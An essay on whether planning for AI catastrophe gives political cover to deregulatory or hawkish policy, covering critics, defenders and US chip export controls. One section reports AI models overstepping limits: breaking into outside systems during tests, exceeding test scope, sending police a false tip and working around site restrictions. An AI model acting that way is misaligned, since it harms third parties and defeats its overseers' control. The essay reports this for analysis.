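# Does planning for AI catastrophe serve neoliberal and neoconservative policy?

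## The objection and the terms it uses

Public argument over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) widened sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some researchers and company heads warned that future systems could kill people on a mass scale, escape human control or cause societies to collapse, and asked governments to prepare. Others thought, largely for non-technical reasons, that the preparation itself would do harm.

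Critics argue that fear of AI catastrophe serves agendas that existed long before anyone in government worried about superhuman machines. Some politicians, officials and companies already wanted fewer rules for business and more public work done by private companies, and some wanted a stronger American military and a weaker China. A frightening account of what AI might do gives them a respectable reason to ask for the same things again. In the critics' view, campaigners who spread the account and governments that plan around it help those agendas, even unintentionally, and draw attention away from the people AI harms today. Defenders of catastrophe planning answer that somebody will make AI policy in any case, so staying out leaves it to the same politicians and companies. They add that warnings of catastrophe have led to regulation that industry fought.

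### Two charges

The objection combines two complaints, one about neoliberalism and one about neoconservatism. The geographer David Harvey, in *A Brief History of Neoliberalism* (2005), described neoliberalism as the theory that people do best when the state secures private property, free markets and free trade and otherwise intervenes as little as possible. A neoliberal agenda therefore favours markets, private provision and light regulation. Its supporters often present it as the only realistic way to run an economy, and Margaret Thatcher's slogan "there is no alternative" became shorthand for that view.

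Critics who say AI warnings serve neoliberal policy start with the warnings' focus on a few extremely powerful models. If the danger lies there, they argue, the few firms able to build such models become the state's indispensable partners. Officials rely on those firms' expertise, and safety rules modelled on their practices cost newcomers more than incumbents. Public debate narrows to how private companies can build the technology safely, leaving out public ownership or not building it at all. The writer Evgeny Morozov made the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 essay.

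Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a similar case in their academic paper *The Stories We Govern By*. They argue that people who warn of extinction favour expert-led governance over wider democratic deliberation, and that this outlook moves attention from present-day measures to speculative long-term risks. Their evidence is a close reading of three manifesto-like texts, which shows much more about what campaigners want than about what legislatures did. The text they chose to represent extinction warnings also gives the objection little support. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to AI development or strict limits on it, and a halt would hurt the largest AI firms most.

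Neoconservatism began among American intellectuals, many of them disillusioned liberals and leftists, and by the 1990s it was mainly a doctrine about foreign policy. William Kristol and Robert Kagan's "Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy" (1996) urged the United States to maintain a "benevolent global hegemony", with higher military spending and active promotion of democracy abroad. Critics who link planning for AI catastrophe to neoconservatism argue that warnings about AI's power also serve as arguments for getting that power first. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is close may conclude that the American armed forces must adopt it early and that China must not have the chips to build it. Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, said the next few years would decide both whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or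 America wins the arms race, according to the AI policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025) in the magazine UnHerd.

Almost nobody in the AI debate identifies as a neoliberal or a neoconservative; opponents apply the labels. "Neoliberal" fits some participants well enough. The investor Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, presents markets as the way "we take care of people we don't know". "Neoconservative" fits worse, because officials who restrict chip sales to China want to keep a lead and deny a rival military advantage, and few of them propose to spread democracy by force. Hausenloy, sorting the factions around the second Trump administration, calls them national security hawks, and "hawkish" is usually more accurate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closer than most to neoconservatism. In a reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz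 reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends chip controls by arguing that they let democracies negotiate AI safety agreements "from a position of strength".

The two charges can also conflict. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, lobbied against the export controls, as a believer in free trade would expect. To the extent that a scenario helped the hawks win that argument, it was bad for the free marketeers.

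### Who is arguing

People who warn of extinction, including MIRI, think AI that surpasses human ability could kill everyone or take control, and they want governments to slow its development or strictly limit it. Critics of present harms, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, focus on surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Accelerationists, of whom Andreessen is the best known, expect rapid technical progress to solve most problems and oppose regulation as an obstacle to it. National security officials mainly want the United States to stay ahead of China, though Hausenloy divides them into those who would speed up American development and those who would rather obstruct China's.

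In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) observed that many "doomers", their word for the extinction camp, lean politically towards techno-libertarians or Washington's security hawks, while critics of present harms share the concerns of the contemporary left. The objection would predict roughly this split. But Arnold and Toner also found that both camps want AI regulated, and that both have reason to support outside audits, public tracking of incidents and clear liability for developers. In their view, the feud between the camps made it easier for industry lobbyists to get their way. Andreessen's manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

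Hausenloy also reports a pattern that weakens the neoconservative charge. The more officials fear AI itself, the more they prefer obstructing China to racing it, and the most fearful would restrain American development in exchange for an agreement that both sides could verify. These are the judgements of well-placed observers, and neither article gives counts.

### The working vocabulary

A *catastrophic scenario* is an account, used for planning, of how advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or social collapse. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives one in a series of public lectures. In it, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escapes its operators' control and tries to overthrow a government. An *existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic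 loss of humanity's prospects. An AI coup that people reversed after a year would be catastrophic but not existential. *Present harms* are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, worse working conditions and fraud.

*Scenario planning* means testing policies against several possible futures without claiming that any one of them will happen. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it, and gives each two endings. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits. In one ending, cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify, keep prices low and spread the benefits. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from an open model, a wave of automated hacking follows, and the United States, the European Union and China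 hurriedly ban the open publication of large models. Without thinking either ending likely, a minister who favours open models can ask what the policy would need to survive both. CFG's answer is strong defences against misuse.

*Political cover* is a respectable reason that lets an actor pursue a policy it already wanted on other grounds. Hausenloy gives the example of a Silicon Valley firm that dislikes regulation and cites Chinese competition as the reason to avoid it. That argument doesn't involve a machine takeover, so firms have other sources of cover. Anyone who blames a catastrophic scenario for a policy therefore has to ask whether the policy would have been adopted without it.

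The term *securitisation* comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It means that a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and the audience accepts exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title is plainly an attempt at securitisation, but a hearing is ordinary politics, and the attempt succeeds only if exceptional measures follow. One witness was more measured, telling the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

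*Regulatory capture* happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler traced American states' weight limits on lorries partly to railways protecting their trade. The AI counterpart would be a licence requiring tests that only the largest laboratories could afford.

### Believing, planning and campaigning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three activities as one. Believing a catastrophic scenario means giving it a probability high enough to worry about; people in the field call such estimates "p(doom)". Planning for it means working out what to do if it happens and committing some resources to preparing. Campaigning on it means presenting it to voters or legislators as a reason for a particular policy.

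People can believe in an AI catastrophe, plan for one or campaign on one without doing all three. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental apocalypse, criticises p(doom) talk and doubts that AI will soon act on motives of its own. It still calls for companies and governments to account for the damage that powerful software can do in the hands of criminals or states, which is planning without the belief. Christiano headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and published little in those years, so the belief and the planning came well before the campaign. In the 2026 lectures, Christiano began to campaign, putting the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and calling for a slowdown. Senator Ted Cruz, by contrast, campaigned on a scenario with no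 sign of a plan for it, remarking on a podcast that if killer robots are coming, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

Critics and defenders often have different activities in mind. Arnold and Toner record the accusation that technology companies perform a sleight of hand, warning of doomsday to draw attention from what their products already do. This accuses the companies of not believing their own warnings. Proof of their sincerity would answer that accusation but not the larger objection, because a sincere campaign can give political cover as well as a cynical one can. A defender who says that prudent governments prepare for unlikely disasters, as they do for pandemics, is defending planning. A critic who objects to the campaign's effect on legislation could agree with that defense.

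Planning is still political, because officials who choose which scenarios to rehearse also influence which agencies and budgets grow, usually with less public scrutiny than a campaign attracts.

### How speculative the scenarios are in late 2026

Planning for an impossible catastrophe would be hard to defend whatever its politics, so the state of the technology matters. In CFG's "Plateau" future, progress levelled off by late 2026, but progress has instead sped up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, had about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to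 help from AI itself. On benchmarks, one year had brought as much progress as the previous two. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and members of the team disagreed on some points. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

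The laboratories have also reported AI models doing things nobody authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, which the company later found in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as severe. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online.

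That excuse does not cover what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases, some of them on American government websites. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reported that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the department's spam filter caught. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to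 persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it could have stopped.

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and informed people interpret them differently. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. Christiano thinks the case went almost as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over and the habit of treating humans as obstacles. We can't tell from these incidents whether future models will acquire those two traits.

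Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. In an outside review that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited; they put less weight on safeguards or on the models' training, and they found the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was light, drawing only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing. In November, METR published a fuller assessment of the danger that AI speeds up its own development, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*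 (2026). METR also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A judgment that risk is low because capabilities are limited holds only while they stay limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and both METR reviews cover models that were already several months old when the reviews appeared.

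## How the argument works and what it assumes

Critics of catastrophe planning describe four ways in which a warning about AI can help people who never shared the worry behind it.

1. Attention is finite. When parliaments, newspapers and research funders spend time and money on a future catastrophe, they have less for the harms AI does now.
2. The warning makes the makers of AI the experts. If the danger lies inside a few very advanced systems, the people who know those systems best are the people who sell them, and governments turn to them for advice.
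3. Talk of survival licenses exceptional measures. This is securitisation, and with AI the measures might be secrecy, emergency powers or military control.
4. Accepting that AI is about to transform everything narrows the debate. Even the industry's opponents then argue only about how to adapt, and the answers on offer tend to suit the industry.

Each can operate without the others. A government could keep up its work on discrimination and still take too much advice from OpenAI.

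### Who makes the argument

The writer Evgeny Morozov coined the term "AGI-ism" in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable and, once made safe, good for everybody. Morozov thinks this belief reinforces three neoliberal biases: that private firms outperform public bodies, that adapting to problems is better than removing their causes, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns. His main example is Uber, which offered itself to cities as public transport and kept fares low while investors covered the losses. When the investors wanted returns, fares rose, and passengers who had relied on Uber instead of buses were stuck. Morozov expects AGI companies to do the same to welfare offices and public safety departments.

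Most of the essay concerns promises about AGI. It discusses warnings mainly where Morozov criticises a proposed government crash programme, a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety", for assuming that there is no alternative to AGI. That criticism applies to people who want AGI built safely, but not to MIRI, which wants nobody to build it.

Morozov drew replies from opposite directions. Walter Donway, on the free-market site Econlib, answered that the real target was capitalism, whose record can't be judged from a handful of recent or merely promised technologies. Donway also saw no particular evidence that AI developers are more neoliberal than other businesspeople. Morozov's claim doesn't depend on their being more neoliberal, since the essay says AGI's promoters share the neoliberal outlook without knowing it. CEPR (2023), the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, objected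 that Morozov presents a choice between market and government when governments always set the rules private firms work under, including patents and copyrights. On that view, a warning matters for the rules it changes.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies corporate power in AI, focused on who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say over facial recognition in schools. AI Now thinks the promise of AGI weakens their position, because it leads people to treat those with technical skill as authorities on medicine, education and everything else. It also argues that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep them from China. But AI Now gives a counterexample to that last claim. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars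 on a Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for new military capabilities and feared Japanese domination in AI. The programme failed, but the administration had funded it without any talk of extinction.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities at University College Cork, uses all four mechanisms. O'Sullivan argues that company heads cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", that urgency about extinction makes public deliberation look like a luxury, and that the warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by a handheld device drops out of the conversation. Yet the essay ends by suggesting that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. People who campaign to prevent extinction from AI ask for much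 the same. O'Sullivan disagrees with them mostly about who should lead and whose problems should come first.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026), the newest academic version of the argument, compares fear of AI to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage far out of proportion to the harm. In Cohen's cases, officials and the press inflate the threat from some despised group, whereas the heads of AI companies inflate fear of their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix think the exceptional measure that results can be leniency. They argue that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the machine, although ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety applied. They also expect strict licences and costly tests to favour the largest laboratories,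 though they say this depends on the design. They criticise protesters too, because people who attack "AI" as a single menacing thing help to confirm the industry's account of how powerful AI is.

Matthew Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly. In his 2026 essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he worries about politicians on the left who accept the technology companies' central claim, that AI will soon change everything. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whom he sees as a sincere opponent of those companies. In February Sanders told the Senate that, according to some very knowledgeable people, superintelligent AI could threaten the human race, and soon afterwards he met Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer. Scherer argues that policymakers who accept the companies' claim consider only the conclusions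 that follow from it, so policy is debated on the industry's terms. He adds that such deference "would make sense if the premise had merit".

### Two versions of the objection

Scherer's qualification separates two objections that critics often treat as one. The sceptical objection is that the catastrophic scenarios are false, so planning for them wastes effort and also gives political cover. The strategic objection is that publicly acknowledging the scenarios helps the wrong people, even if the scenarios are plausible. Scherer makes the sceptical objection. O'Sullivan is closer to the strategic one, granting that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed more grounded discussions of safety. Morozov leaves open whether AGI will be an existential threat.

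People accept the two versions for different reasons. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares researchers who work on present harms with those who work on keeping advanced AI under control. It finds that they disagree partly about how likely uncontrollable AI is and partly about moral priorities. One side mainly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other puts those who already carry the heaviest burdens first. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is quite possible can therefore still object to the attention it gets.

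The sceptical and strategic versions of the argument need different replies. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable and harder to control answers the sceptical version, but a strategic critic can accept all of it. Evidence that warnings led to rules that companies fought answers the strategic version, but it won't persuade a sceptic, who thinks that enforcing even a good rule against an imaginary danger wastes regulators' time.

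The sceptical version of the argument has become weaker. Scherer describes AI agents as language models linked together, which often repeat and amplify errors instead of correcting them. This is hard to reconcile with agents breaking into outside companies' systems during tests, or with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. AI Now relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but that survey is now old. It has become much harder to doubt that AI systems are capable, though a sceptic can still doubt that they will want to take over.

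The worry about a financial bubble, the main subject of Scherer's essay, also does not require AI to be a sham. Scherer concedes that a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run, because many loans for data centres fall due within a few years. Varoufakis (2026), a former Greek finance minister, goes further in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, arguing that AI is both a bubble about to burst and a force about to prove the doubters wrong.

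### What three manifestos can show

Some of the evidence for narrowed debate comes from the study already mentioned, in which Oldenburg and Papyshev examined one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They compared each text's account of desirable or dangerous futures, the present social order, the role of science and technology, and how much power people have to change course.

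On the last dimension, they unexpectedly found that all three texts treat the future as nearly settled unless people adopt the proposed remedy. MIRI expects extinction unless there is a global "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance so long as regulators stay away. DAIR expects technology to keep reproducing inequality unless the communities it affects take control. People who warn of catastrophe and their critics therefore share a sense of inevitability.

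Three texts are enough to show how the ideas in an outlook fit together and that serious organisations hold it, but not how common it is within each camp or whether it has changed. MIRI is a particularly awkward representative of people who fear catastrophe, because many of them want AGI built carefully, and those are the people Morozov's criticism fits. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot and that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, which they suggest studying through interviews.

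They also looked briefly at government policy, and their findings weaken the link between catastrophe and the belief that AI is unavoidable. Brazil's strategy treats AI as a precondition for economic progress and China's treats it as indispensable to modernisation and social stability, but neither government says much about extinction. Governments evidently have other reasons for concluding that AI is unavoidable.

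### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The claim that warnings divert attention has had one careful philosophical examination. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it in explicit steps. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the team isn't neutral. Their version has two premises:

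1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation; it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues tested the first premise by asking three questions about each effect.

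| Supposed effect | Has it happened? | Did the warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; more money could pay for work on present harms too |
| Executives dominate debate and favour self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Unlikely; tobacco and energy executives dominated their own debates while playing risks down | It could, but firms in other industries lobby the same way |
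| Companies steer discussion to future risks | Limited evidence; Google took its image generator offline in 2024 over biased and inaccurate pictures | Unlikely; whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI discouraged staff from reporting risks at all | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not; California passed laws on deepfakes | Unlikely; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

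They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. A large danger with many possible causes can lead people to look harder at all of them, and interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction spread. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias would spend money cleaning training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might think useless. They conclude that critics have largely failed to support the claim.

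That seems right for the claim as they state it, but the test covers only part of the objection. Their two premises cover attention and expertise, but little about exceptional measures and nothing about opponents who adopt the industry's premise. On causes, they mostly offer a rival explanation that sounds more likely, without data that could decide between the two. Their political examples also end in 2024.

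Some of those examples support either side. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job displacement, while O'Sullivan notes that its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether to count topics or binding duties. The Californian veto also supports either side. The governor stopped a bill about catastrophe, but the legislature had already passed it, and one of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might do as much damage, an argument that critics concerned with present harms could also make.

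Campaigners can also use the point about finite attention against almost any cause, including opposition to clear present harms such as data centres. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) support local campaigns over land and energy prices but fear that they obscure the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who worry about control dispute that their field takes resources from others. The claim that one cause draws attention or resources from another needs measurement more than further argument, and later experiments on public opinion have provided some.

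### Replies from the left, and to it

In 2026 the argument moved to whether the left had damaged itself by dismissing AI. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe chatbots as machines that predict words and understand nothing. He traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. No improvement in performance could refute that, and Kagan-Kans thinks people who repeat it mistake a philosophical position for a measurement. In the autumn of 2025 one of the four magazines, *n+1*, predicted that progress would stall. Three much stronger models came out a few weeks later.

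Kagan-Kans argues that a movement which thinks AI is fake can only wait for the bubble to burst, while the right decides what to do about jobs, public services and treaties. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made a similar appeal in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely compared the present to the drafting of a constitution by "unelected techno-capitalists".

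These answers work well against the sceptical version but less well against the strategic one, whose supporters think the left loses by joining the debate on the industry's terms. Kagan-Kans opens by quoting an OpenAI executive who says the left has "abdicated" its role.

In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant disputes the diagnosis. He points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to the actors' and screenwriters' strikes of 2023, and to state laws with majority support. He attributes much of the concern to left-liberal criticism of what managers do with AI and of what data centres consume, and he suspects that accusations of ignorance are meant to change the terms of the debate. He does think AI is useful, and told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that there is little dispute that it can write code.

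Events have borne out part of this. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. A poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that 49 per cent of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16 per cent opposed one. So a movement can win without catastrophic scenarios, which weakens the defence that nobody else will oppose the industry. It is less clear that the left is the one winning. Axios names both Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among those attacking AI on behalf of working people, and Merchant admits that the companies' own talk of automating every job has helped persuade people.

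Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups pressing for AI rules in California, has more at stake in the answer than either writer. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy accepts most of Kagan-Kans's complaint, but for a different reason. Bracy argues that whether AGI is close "doesn't really matter" politically, because the technology is already changing society, and that the left needs a programme for AI both as it is and as it might become. Bracy finds phrases such as "algorithmic bias" too abstract to move anyone, and thinks conservatives do better because they talk about children, marriages and the dignity of work. Bracy's practical model is a New Orleans conference run by the Future of Life Institute, where people from Sanders's end of politics to Bannon's agreed on a declaration that covered both corporate power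 and protection of the family.

Bracy's position is the best answer to the strategic version. Scherer assumes that anyone who accepts rapid change must accept the industry's conclusions. But a programme designed, as in scenario planning, to work whether AI stalls or advances rapidly does not require accepting them. The difficulty is practical because, according to Bracy, progressives have neither the money nor an agreed story. Bracy also says AI safety groups save their harshest criticism for progressives, so an alliance may not last.

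### Planning without the panic

Some critics accept that AI could do enormous damage but reject the way campaigners reason about it. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, took this position in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but refuse to make AGI the sole focus. They mainly criticize a calculation in which even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any injustice to people alive now. They add that the 1 per cent is somebody's opinion about an event without precedent, unlike the odds of a coin toss.

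Loi and colleagues also think the method misses slower disasters. Rights violations could weaken democracies, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and a world that can't cooperate could not handle an existential threat. This gives someone who fears extinction a reason to care about present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues would probably agree. Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that a focus on distant risks suits companies because it threatens no current business. A halt to training new models would threaten that business immediately. A warning also doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future, since a modest chance of killing people alive today is reason enough to prepare.

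In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what preparation might look like. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They contrast two strategies. Nonproliferation tries to keep powerful models in few hands, through licences, limits on open models or controls on chips. Resilience strengthens whatever an attacker would target, with more secure software or better defences against epidemics, so that society can withstand an attack regardless of which model the attacker used.

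They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build strong models spreads quickly. Nonproliferation also concentrates power in a few companies, so everyone would be affected if those companies failed. They argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, while resilience helps in either case.

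Their case meets the strategic objection almost completely. Much of the money would go to hospitals, software maintainers and disease laboratories, and politicians wouldn't have to predict catastrophe to justify spending it. The case is weakest against the scenario that most alarms Christiano, in which AI systems act together and faster than human defenders can respond. Better defenses would help there too, but probably not enough. The pace of AI development in 2026 has also made it harder to count on having decades to adapt.

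### The opposite complaint

Libertarian critics think the same warnings lead to too much regulation. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, Andreessen dismisses people who want precautionary rules as "Luddites" or "communists". Loi and colleagues note that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has warned of an "apocalyptic" threat from world government that would constrain innovation. Scherer presents Thiel's early funding of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, as a sign of where fear of superintelligence comes from. But MIRI now asks for global controls on AI, the kind of structure Thiel warns against, so his funding evidently did not make it an ally.

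The left and the libertarians could both be right about a single law, since a costly licence burdens start-ups and shelters the firms that can pay for it. But they disagree about which direction warnings push policy as a whole, so they can't both be right about that. Whom a given rule favours depends on its thresholds, its exemptions and who lobbied for it.

### A worked example

The neoconservative charge depends on two beliefs that interact, one about a rival country and one about AI.

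Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm. If the United States races to build advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If it holds back, the chance is 2 per cent. A rival's victory would cause 20 units of harm. It can happen only if the United States holds back, and its probability is then *q*.

- Expected cost of racing: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- Expected cost of restraint: 0.02 × 100 + 20*q* = 2 + 20*q*

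Restraint is better when 2 + 20*q* is less than 10, or when *q* is below 0.4. An official who puts *q* at 0.3 expects a loss of 8 from restraint and chooses it. A colleague who puts *q* at 0.5 expects a loss of 12 from restraint and chooses to race. They agree about the danger of AI but choose different policies because they have different beliefs about the rival.

In general, restraint is the better choice while *q* is below *dC*/*V*, where *d* is the amount by which restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, *C* is the cost of catastrophe and *V* is the cost of the rival's victory. The overall level of danger does not affect this threshold, so a high estimate of the danger supports restraint only if restraint would reduce it. If racing carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and restraint 48 per cent, the danger would be far greater, but *d* would be only 0.02 and restraint would be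 the better choice only while *q* was below 0.1.

If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Raising the cost from 100 to 300, for example, raises the threshold to 1.2, which no probability can reach. Many people who fear extinction reason this way, which fits Hausenloy's observation that the most fearful officials prefer restraint. The example also assumes that a rival who wins does so safely. If the rival's victory brought an extra 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold in the original example would fall from 0.4 to about 0.27, and racing would look better.

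The case for hawkish policy therefore depends on the race narrative, with a fairly high *q*, which a catastrophic scenario alone doesn't establish. The example also shows why someone who fears AI might support chip controls without caring about American primacy. If controls cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.3, restraint becomes a viable choice.

### Four questions for each case

Anyone who suspects that a catastrophic scenario gave cover to a policy can put four questions to the record.

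1. Which scenario did people invoke, and who invoked it? A scientist describing an AI takeover and a minister describing a Chinese victory may both say "catastrophe", and only the scientist is warning about the machines.
2. What policy followed? A speech or a hearing is weaker evidence than a binding rule or a budget, and exceptional measures have to be exceptional by the standards of the field.
3. Who gained? Firms that gain from a rule don't usually spend money fighting it, so lobbying records are often more informative than public statements.
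4. Would the policy probably have come without the scenario? Earlier drafts help to answer this, as do the demands its sponsors made before anyone mentioned catastrophe, and similar policies in places where nobody did.

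## United States chip export controls from 2022

The American controls on chip exports to China are the best evidence for the claim that fear of AI catastrophe serves hawkish policy. Several people who helped shape them had worked on existential risk, and a foundation concerned about global catastrophes funded two of the institutions that critics hold responsible for the controls.

### What the 2022 rules restricted

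On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, restricted both the chips China could buy and the chips it could make. Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed a licence to supply factories in China that made advanced memory chips or logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and officials would refuse the licence by default if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans needed permission to help such a factory with its work. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in US policy on technology exports to China in decades.

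The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations faster and commit human rights abuses. One official mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but only in connection with surveillance and military strength. The document does not mention human extinction or loss of control over AI.

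Six days later, bureau officials described a broader aim at a public briefing. They linked the rules to a speech in which Jake Sullivan had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). That is a goal of American primacy, and Sullivan set it two months before ChatGPT came out.

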